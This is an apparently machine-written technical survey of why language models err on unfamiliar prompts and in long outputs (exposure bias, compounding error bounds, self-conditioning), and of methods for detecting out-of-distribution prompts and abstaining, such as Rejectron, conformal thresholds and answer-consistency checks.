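Language models became well known for miscounting the letters in a word. Kalai and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's errors in counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" mainly to a poor model rather than an unfamiliar prompt, although few web pages state the answer. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also miscounted the Ds, with answers as high as 6 and 7.

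Their prompt told the models to give only the number, so V3 couldn't spell the word out first, as DeepSeek-R1 did in its chain of thought. Splitting words into tokens doesn't hide the letters completely. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are each a single token, it got 99.9% right. The hard part seems to be counting letters without writing them down.

A number's frequency in training text can still affect which wrong answer a model gives. In one of McCoy and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 answered 30 both for a text with 30 letters and for one with 29. The number 30 is much more common than 29 in ordinary text. By the reasoning from Bayes' rule, a model that can't count exactly will lean towards common numbers, so poor counting and a skewed training distribution can contribute to the same error.

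Results from 2026 also suggest that a model's skill and its written steps matter more than whether a task is unfamiliar. Kelly and colleagues recorded 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. The smallest, fastest models made 111 of these mistakes, although all the models received the same questions. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning lowered the share of mathematical and symbolic families it answered correctly all 16 times from 97.5% to 55.1%, while the share for families about pictures fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

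### Problems nobody had solved

Models solved open problems in mathematics in 2026, so novelty alone does not make them fail. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress, made with AI, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They also mention a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No training corpus could have contained these results, because nobody had found them before.

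The prompts, however, were in distribution, and only the correct response was new. Mathematicians have written about the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so a request to prove it is far more familiar than a message in a cipher with a shift of 2. The lower bounds on hallucination apply to arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday. They do not apply to a proof, because it follows from known mathematics by rules that a model can learn.

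An open problem also has no accepted solution for a model to repeat by mistake, whereas an altered riddle resembles a well-known one whose answer is now wrong. A mathematician also needs only one valid proof. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of finding one on each attempt, and a computer can check every attempt, 5,000 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing a proof. Someone who asks a chatbot a riddle about feathers and lead usually gets one answer and has no program to check it.

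## How a model's own output can take it out of distribution

A familiar prompt can still lead a language model into unfamiliar text, because the model generates each token from the prompt and all the tokens it has already written. In pretraining, the earlier tokens come from human text, but in use, the model writes many of them itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If the model makes an early mistake, it has to continue from a context that may be unlike anything in its training data.

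Researchers measure the effect of a model's own output by comparing its error when it continues reference text with its error when it continues text it wrote itself. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports this comparison for a model trained to imitate a larger one, using 1,000 responses of more than 100 tokens. The gap between the two errors widened as the responses got longer. The prompts came from the same distribution as the training prompts, so a shift in prompts can't explain the gap.

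### Growth with the square of the length

The standard argument about compounding errors comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task, such as driving a car in a video game, by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the program's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the program errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert encounters, and the penalty for each step is at most 1. Over T steps, its expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

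Until its first mistake, the program stays in the same situations as the expert, so its chance of making any mistake in T steps is at most Tε. After a mistake, it may be somewhere the expert never went, such as off the road, where its low error rate in training may not hold. It could then get every remaining step wrong, adding at most T mistakes. Multiplying Tε by T gives the limit of T²ε.

For example, suppose a model writes a story about a heroine called Ann, who has a sister called Beth. Whenever the model mentions the heroine, it copies the name it used last, but with probability 0.1% it switches to the other sister's name. In human stories the last name used is always right, so the model's error rate on them is 0.1%. In its own story, a single slip turns Ann into Beth until another slip turns her back. The t-th mention is wrong with probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2, and adding these up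 gives the expected number of wrong names:

| Mentions of the heroine | Continuing human text | Continuing its own text | Limit, T²ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

When the number of mentions rises from 10 to 100, the number of wrong names rises by a factor of about 86, close to the 100 that quadratic growth would give. Growth then slows because the name is never wrong more than half the time. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites the same formula, from work by Kääriäinen, as evidence that quadratic growth can occur.

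They also prove a bound that shows when the extra cost grows only linearly with the length of the task, T. Let ε now be the program's error rate in the situations it gets itself into, and let u be the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε. If the expert could recover within a few steps, as a driver can steer back from the edge of the road, u stays small however long the task is. If a mistake sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic in T again.

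In the story, a competent author who found "Beth" in the draft would write "Ann" at the next mention, so u is 1. But the model's error rate over 100 mentions in its own text is 4.7%, not 0.1%. To lower that rate, the model needs training on drafts that contain a slip followed by the right name. Published text probably contains few such examples, because authors and editors remove most slips. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, collects them by letting the program act, recording what the expert would have done in each situation the program reached, and retraining the program on all the data so far.

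### Translation outside the training domain

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, connected exposure bias to shifts in the input. They trained German–English translation systems on medical texts and tested them on four other kinds of text, including laws, film subtitles and the Koran. Two evaluators counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. Hallucinations made up 1% to 2% of translations of medical text and 33% to 35% of translations of the other texts. One system translated a verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines".

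To find out why, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities that a system gave to the words of the correct translation and to those of a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar source texts, the system gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only in the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable, so a hallucination that got past the opening lost almost no probability relative to the correct translation. On medical source texts, the system gave the correct opening a much stronger advantage and seldom began a hallucination. The shift in inputs therefore made a wrong opening more likely, and the system tended to continue it because it relied on its own earlier words.

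They then trained the systems further on their own candidate translations, rewarding those closest to the reference. Hallucinations on unfamiliar texts fell from 35% to 29% in one system and from 33% to 26% in another, while translation quality on medical texts hardly changed. Exposure bias was probably part of the cause, but about four-fifths of the hallucinations remained. The extra training also replaced a penalty on single words with a score for the whole translation, which may account for some of the improvement. Researchers already disagreed about how much exposure bias matters, and Wang and Sennrich concluded that its importance varies substantially between datasets.

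### Running totals with errors in the history

Language models can become less accurate after making errors, even on a task where one mistake needn't make the next step wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

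If a model got each step right with a constant probability p, it would have an even chance of completing ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps without error. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. But the accuracy of the models Sinha and colleagues tested fell as the task went on. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so errors carried forward from earlier turns don't by themselves explain the decline.

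To test whether the growing length of the conversation caused the decline in accuracy, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. At turn 100, smaller models did worse than at the start even with an error-free history, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Adding errors to the history lowered it further, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose.

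The bad history may not have been out of distribution. In human writing, a page of sums with many mistakes probably has more mistakes further down, so a model that has learned to predict such text well should predict more of them. Sinha and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, and it would account for why larger models, which are better at predicting text, were also affected.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that the experimenters removed earlier reasoning from the history, so the model approached each turn more independently. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Ordinary models told to think step by step still self-conditioned, but they lacked the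 reinforcement learning and kept their earlier reasoning in the history.

Other remedies were less reliable. Deleting all but the latest turns improved accuracy, but this only works for tasks that don't need the older turns. Telling models to check their previous total before continuing helped the Gemma 3 models early on, but the checks then used up their context window. Qwen3's reasoning models often made mistakes in the checks.

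Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six numbers at once with at least 80% accuracy, while DeepSeek-R1 could add over 100 and GPT-5 could add 2,176. These are 2025 models, and Sinha and colleagues describe their results as observations about current models that further training might change.

They also read records of failed attempts by AI agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They estimate that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, such as when an agent kept rewording a search that had found nothing useful. This is weaker evidence than the running totals, because nobody edited the agents' histories to test whether the agents would then have succeeded.

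### The HalluGuard bound

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, combine errors from mismatched data and errors that grow during generation in one inequality. They represent the correct response and the model's response as points in an embedding space and limit the distance between them. With several quantities gathered into a, b and c, the inequality is

distance ≤ (1 + a + b · mismatch / signal) · d + c · (e^(βT) − 1).

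Here d is the smallest distance from the correct response that the model's representations allow. The mismatch is a distance between two distributions of prompts, and the signal is how strongly the model's features represent the task. T is the response length, and β is the rate at which a small disturbance in the model's internal state grows from one token to the next.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that reasoning errors grow exponentially with length, but the inequality is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that such growth happens. If β is 0.01, the factor e^(βT) − 1 is 1.7 for 100 tokens and about 22,000 for 1,000. If all embeddings have length 1, as is common, no two of them are more than 2 apart, so a limit that high is useless. The paper also leaves several constants unspecified, and distance is not an error rate, since a wrong birthday may lie very close to the right one in the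 embedding space.

A more basic problem is that the proof invokes Bernstein's inequality, which limits the probability of a large deviation, but then uses the exponential factor to limit the deviation's size. The last term is supposed to limit how far a sampled response lies from the model's average response. If disturbances don't grow, β can be 0 and the term vanishes, so every sample would have to equal the average. A model that chooses between two different answers by a coin toss never satisfies this, however stable its internal state is.

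The detector that Zeng and colleagues built from these ideas achieved an AUROC of 0.82 on a set of maths problems, higher than all 11 methods they compared it with. But it uses a simplified score because they consider the full inequality impractical to compute, so its success doesn't confirm that error grows exponentially.

Other theories also depend on assumptions about recovery. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an error. This is reasonable for a short final answer, but less so for a chain of thought in which the model can correct a mistake before answering.

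### Whether word-by-word generation causes hallucination

Kalai and colleagues argue that producing one word at a time is not what causes language models to hallucinate. They write that "from a purely statistical perspective, ignoring computation", it matters no more than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. Any distribution over complete responses is a product of probabilities for successive words, so generating text this way doesn't restrict which distributions a model can represent. Their lower bound on error is also the same whether a model writes a birthday digit by digit or picks the whole date at once.

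When a model completes "Adam Kalai was born on" with a wrong date, the error comes from the missing fact, and writing the sentence in a different order wouldn't supply it. Once the model has written that opening, it has to continue with a date, whether or not it has learned the right one. But a model that matches its training data will write such openings about as often as people do, and people mostly write them when they know the date.

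Exposure bias can also occur in models that don't write from left to right. *MemDLM* (2026) describes a test on a diffusion language model, which starts with a fully masked response and fills in tokens over several passes. The model predicted the remaining tokens less well when it had filled in the others itself than when they came from a reference response. The ratio between the two losses rose steeply over the passes. Like models that write from left to right, diffusion models build on their own earlier output.

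*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows how this fits with Kalai and colleagues' position. The pretraining penalties for the individual tokens of a text add up to the penalty for the whole text, so next-token training fits the distribution of complete texts. If the model class contains the true distribution, a model trained on enough examples comes close to it, and this guarantee doesn't get worse as texts get longer.

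If the model class doesn't contain the true distribution, as is likely for human language, error can grow with the length of the text. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which some available model is close to the truth, but next-token training selects another whose squared distance from the truth grows in proportion to length, up to a constant. In principle, a different method could avoid this growth using the same kind of data. But they prove that no objective that sums separate losses for each token can avoid it in general, and that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can prevent it entirely, even for a simple class of models. This result is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' qualifier "ignoring computation", and they accept that a particular architecture can add errors beyond their lower bound.

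The two accounts therefore mostly explain different errors. A model that invents a stranger's birthday lacks a fact, and would lack it even if it never read its own output. In Sinha and colleagues' task, every number was in the prompt, so missing facts can't explain the wrong totals.

Both causes can affect the same response. A model writing a biography may invent a birth date and then use it to calculate a false age at graduation.

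## Detecting unfamiliar prompts and abstaining

Given the lower bounds on generation error, a model can avoid errors only by abstaining instead of guessing. At the genealogy service, the model that replied "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person made no errors but was no use for 80% of the questions. A useful method therefore has to limit abstentions as well as errors.

### Rejecting inputs with a guarantee

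No learner can guarantee a low error rate after an arbitrary shift if it has to label every input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) therefore lets the classifier reject some inputs, and calls this PQ learning, where P and Q are its names for μ and ν. The learner receives n labeled inputs from μ and n unlabeled inputs from ν. It has to keep two rates low: the share of inputs from ν that it accepts and labels wrongly, and the share of inputs from μ that it rejects. It can't guarantee that it will reject few inputs from ν, because it may have to reject all of them if they are all unlike the training data.

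With 99% confidence, their algorithm, Rejectron, achieves

(accepted and wrong, under ν) ≤ 2ε and (rejected, under μ) ≤ ε, with ε = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 59/n.

Here d is the VC dimension of the set of classifiers, the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. For filters that block messages with more than a set number of links, d is 1, so with a million inputs of each kind, ε is about 1.1%. However much the mail changes, such a filter mislabels at most 2.2% of it and abstains on at most 1.1% of mail like that in training.

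The rejection rate in use can exceed ε by at most the total variation distance, and it is also at most ε times the largest density ratio. For a shift as large as the swap between English and Portuguese mail, where the distance is 0.90 and the largest ratio is 19, these limits are 91% and 21%.

Rejectron first trains an ordinary classifier, h, on the labeled data. It then searches for another classifier that agrees with h on all the training inputs but disagrees with it on as many of the new inputs as possible, and it rejects every input on which the two differ. It repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs.

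Suppose all the legitimate mail in training has at most 3 links, all the spam has at least 20, and the filter h blocks messages with more than 5. A filter that blocks messages with more than 15 fits the training data equally well. If many new messages have 6 to 15 links, Rejectron finds this second filter and rejects those messages. If almost none do, it can let h classify the few that do.

The classifier h makes few errors on accepted inputs because the correct rule is one of the classifiers Rejectron searches. The correct rule agrees with h on the training data, so if h were wrong on many accepted inputs, the search would find the correct rule and Rejectron would reject those inputs. Rejectron also rejects few familiar inputs, because it never rejects a training example, and a rule that accepts n examples from μ probably accepts most other inputs from μ.

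The proof assumes that one classifier in the set is right about every input, both in training and in use. If the best classifier is wrong 2% of the time under each distribution, no learner can guarantee that both rates will be below 5%. The guarantee is also uninformative when d is large relative to n, as it is for big neural networks. The same problem arises with arbitrary facts. If the answers to a million yes-or-no questions are independent, d is a million, and ε stays above 1 until there are more than 150 million examples.

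Goldwasser and colleagues used handwritten letters to show why a learner needs to see inputs from deployment as well as training data. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters, found one misclassified image of each, and filled half of a test set with barely altered copies of those images. SelectiveNet, a network that learns from training data alone which inputs to reject, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.8% on the adversarial test. The second figure is too high for a test set that is half ordinary letters, so it probably covers only the copies. A simplified version of Goldwasser and colleagues' method, which trains a discriminator to tell the test images from the training images, rejected few ordinary letters and left few errors among the images it accepted.

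Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a price on abstention instead. An error costs 1 and an abstention costs a smaller amount, α. Many classifiers may fit the training labels, and any of them could be the correct rule. Their algorithm decides when to abstain by minimising the cost in the worst of these cases, which it can calculate without knowing μ, ν or the correct rule. The expected cost per input is at most

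α · TV(μ, ν) + 2d · log₂(3n) / n.

If α is 0.1 and the total variation distance is 0.2, the link filter's expected loss with a million examples is at most slightly over 0.02, compared with 0.1 for always abstaining. The bound's second term also shrinks faster than ε does in PQ learning as the data grow. Both algorithms need a routine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any given dataset, which is computationally hard even for many simple sets of classifiers.

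### When OOD detection cannot be learned

Most OOD detectors must learn from familiar inputs alone, because they have no sample of the inputs they will meet in use. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when this is possible. They call detection learnable if, with enough training data, a detector comes close to the lowest error that any detector of its type could achieve, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

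Detection is not learnable if those pairs include all possible distributions, because the familiar and unfamiliar distributions can overlap. Suppose some kind of message occurs in both. A detector should accept it if unfamiliar messages are rare in use and reject it if unfamiliar messages are common, but the training data are the same in both cases.

Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, a detector can't always learn to tell them apart. Fang and colleagues proved this for detectors with a finite VC dimension, and Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) extended the result to all detectors in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. A finite sample leaves gaps between the training examples, and unfamiliar inputs could lie in any of those gaps.

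Detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any input within that distance of a training example, and it will reject fewer familiar inputs as the sample grows. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that detection is learnable when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap and have sufficiently smooth densities. They suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have properties like these.

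Some unfamiliar prompts, such as requests in a language missing from the training data, do lie far from the familiar ones. But the positive results don't help with altered riddles, or with a question about a stranger's birthday, which has the same form as one about Einstein's. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of their earlier work, proves similar impossibility results for AUROC and concludes that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere.

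### Perplexity and distance for generated text

The simplest rule for a classifier is to abstain when its highest class probability is below a threshold. This works if the classifier is less confident on unfamiliar inputs. It often is when those inputs are of ordinary magnitude, but not when they are scaled up by a large factor. For generated text, the corresponding measure is the perplexity of the model's own output.

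Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, found that perplexity is a poor guide to whether a prompt is unfamiliar. They fine-tuned a model to summarise BBC articles and tested it on other texts. Its perplexity was lower on average for CNN and Daily Mail articles than for BBC articles, even though its whole summary of some CNN articles was "All images are copyrighted".

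Their alternative uses embeddings. They average the model's internal vectors over the tokens of a text, and describe the training texts' averages by their mean m and covariance matrix Σ. The distance of a new text with average x is

D(x) = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m),

which gives more weight to directions in which the training texts vary little. They then subtract the same kind of distance from general web text, so that the score is high only if a text is further from the training data than from the web at large. The table gives the AUROC for separating unfamiliar texts from BBC articles using the generated summary.

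| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Relative distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

A model that declined every unfamiliar article would withhold many good summaries, so Ren and colleagues also tried to predict quality. In their approach, called selective generation, the system shows an output only if its predicted quality is high. Human raters scored 100 summaries from each of four sources. The next table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the summaries matched the human ratings, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no association.

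| Measure | BBC articles only | All four sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Distance was almost useless for finding bad summaries of BBC articles, but it helped when the sources were mixed, because the model summarised the unfamiliar ones worse. Perplexity was more useful on the BBC articles than on unfamiliar sources, and its correlation with the ratings fell to 0.068 on chat messages. Combining distance and perplexity worked best on the mixed sources, though with a correlation of 0.415, many good summaries still ranked below bad ones. Distance had a smaller advantage in translation, where on its own it beat perplexity only when the system declined more than 65% of the texts.

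### Modelling normal prompts

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies OOD detection to safety. Its detector, T3, learns what ordinary prompts look like and flags the rest, without training on harmful examples. It compares each prompt with about 40,000 ordinary ones. For each of three embedding models, it computes four numbers that describe the prompt's position among its nearest neighbours, including one for whether the prompt lies inside the region ordinary prompts occupy. A statistical model fitted to these numbers for ordinary prompts then scores each new prompt.

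On one collection of hate speech and offensive posts, T3 caught 95% of the harmful texts while flagging 3.5% of safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues compare this with 61.7% for what they call the best competing method, but their results also include 10.7% for Perspective API, a commercial tool. T3 did much worse on some sets of harmful requests. To catch 95% of those in BeaverTails or XSTest, it flagged between 78% and 88% of safe prompts.

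The test design probably inflates T3's scores. The harmful texts came from the benchmarks and the safe ones from collections of instructions for chatbots, so a detector that only distinguished social media posts from instructions would also have scored well. But T3 also achieved an AUROC of 0.98 on harmful requests reworded as innocent study questions, which this difference in sources doesn't easily explain.

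T3 detects harmful prompts, not wrong answers. A polite question about a stranger's birthday is typical, so nothing about it would cause T3 to flag it, even if the model answers incorrectly.

### Conformal thresholds

Every score needs a threshold for abstaining. Conformal methods use held-out prompts with known answers to choose one that limits how often the model answers wrongly. With 999 held-out prompts, for example, each prompt is assigned the model's confidence if its answer is wrong and zero if it is right. The threshold is the 50th highest of these values, and the model answers a new prompt only if its confidence is above the threshold. If new prompts come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the chance that the model answers a new prompt wrongly is at most 5%.

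The model can then err only if the new prompt's score ranks among the top 50 of all 1,000. If the new prompt comes from the same distribution as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance of an error is at most 5%. This holds for any model and any measure of confidence, although a poor measure makes the model abstain more often. The 5% is a share of all prompts, so if the model answers only a tenth of them, half of its answers could be wrong.

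After a shift, the new prompt is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking by score. The limits for a fixed classifier still apply, so the 5% can grow by at most the total variation distance, and by at most a factor of the largest density ratio. Under covariate shift, weighting every prompt, including the new one, by its density ratio restores the original guarantee. The threshold must then be high enough that the new prompt and the held-out prompts that score above it together have at most 5% of the total weight.

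This can force the model to abstain on unfamiliar prompts, however confident it is. If the 999 held-out weights average 1, a new prompt with a weight of 53 has 53 / 1,052, or 5.04%, of the total weight. Because that is more than 5%, no threshold is high enough for the model to answer. For prompts that are absent from μ, the method meets its guarantee by never answering. The method also needs the density ratios, which developers usually have to estimate with a discriminator.

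### Comparing two answers

The 2026 *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues tests a simpler rule on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. A model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. The error rates in the table are calculated from the scores the paper reports with and without a penalty for errors.

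| Model | Correct, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and about two thirds of the errors, but it also lowered the accuracy of all four models. A developer who is competing on accuracy would therefore leave it out. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state their scoring rule in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L and abstaining scores 0, a model that is right with probability p should answer when p − (1 − p) · L is positive, or

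p > L / (1 + L).

The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

When the rule was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, though, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Stating the rule alone didn't make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

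In a separate comparison, abstaining reduced wrong answers much more than correct ones. When the questions didn't mention scoring, GPT-5-mini gave wrong answers to 20.8% of them and no answer to 63.2%. The older o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8% and no answer to 2.6%. It answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, 20.6% against 16.0%. When the instructions told the models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini gave wrong answers to 76.7% and correct ones to 21.8%. By abstaining, it had therefore given about 6 fewer correct answers and about 56 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

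This is strong evidence that abstention can reduce errors on rare facts, but it isn't a test of distribution shift. A question about which years someone was vice president has a familiar form, but is hard because few documents contain the answer. The experiment didn't vary how far the prompts were from the training data, or apply a threshold chosen on one kind of prompt to another kind.

### The detector is exposed to shift too

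A detector is a classifier with its own training data, so it can fail on data unlike that training data, as the hallucination detectors did on new datasets. Developers can use familiar prompts to test and adjust how often a detector flags them, but they can't know how many unfamiliar prompts it will miss until they have some to test.

Detection also depends on which examples are used as familiar. Ganguly and colleagues took a collection of paired chatbot responses, used the ones people had preferred as T3's familiar examples, and tested whether it could flag the ones they had rejected. Its AUROC was about 0.5, no better than chance, and the other methods did no better. The preferred responses already contained a lot of toxic text, and most differed little from the rejected ones.

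Checking for consistency doesn't avoid the problem, because the same model produces and judges the answers. If it gives the stock answer to an altered riddle on both attempts, that answer passes the check. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always failed on the same questions, so comparing two of its answers would expose an error only if it gave two different wrong answers.

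PQ learning deals with the difficulty more directly, since Rejectron uses the new inputs to determine what to reject. A company that runs a chatbot has plenty of unlabeled prompts from its users, but it would need a new sample whenever the prompts changed. The theory also covers classifiers, not models that write free text, and the method doesn't help with concept shift, which can leave the prompts unchanged.

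### Unfamiliar prompts with correct answers

An objection to all these detectors is that models often respond correctly to unfamiliar prompts. Ren and colleagues tested a translation system on legal texts from a different collection than its training data. None of their scores flagged these texts as unfamiliar. The legal texts shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did, and the system translated them better than the other new texts, so declining them because of their source would have been a mistake.

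Whether a model should decline unfamiliar prompts depends on how often it gets them wrong and how much harm an error does. Suppose a tenth of a service's prompts are unfamiliar, and the model is wrong on 20% of those and 2% of the rest. Declining all the unfamiliar ones lowers the error rate from 3.8% to 1.8% of all prompts, but it gives up four correct answers for every error it prevents. Under the scoring rule above, that is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is more than four times the credit for a correct answer. At the genealogy service, where the model was wrong about nearly every unfamiliar person, almost any penalty would justify abstaining.

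Abstention can also burden some groups more than others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a classifier may reject some groups' inputs more often than others', and that developers may use abstention as an excuse not to collect representative data. A spam filter that abstained on every Portuguese message would misclassify none of them, but the recipients would have to sort those messages themselves. Kalai and Kanade suggest passing rejected inputs to a person or to a slower and more expensive model, which reduces the burden on whoever is waiting for an answer.
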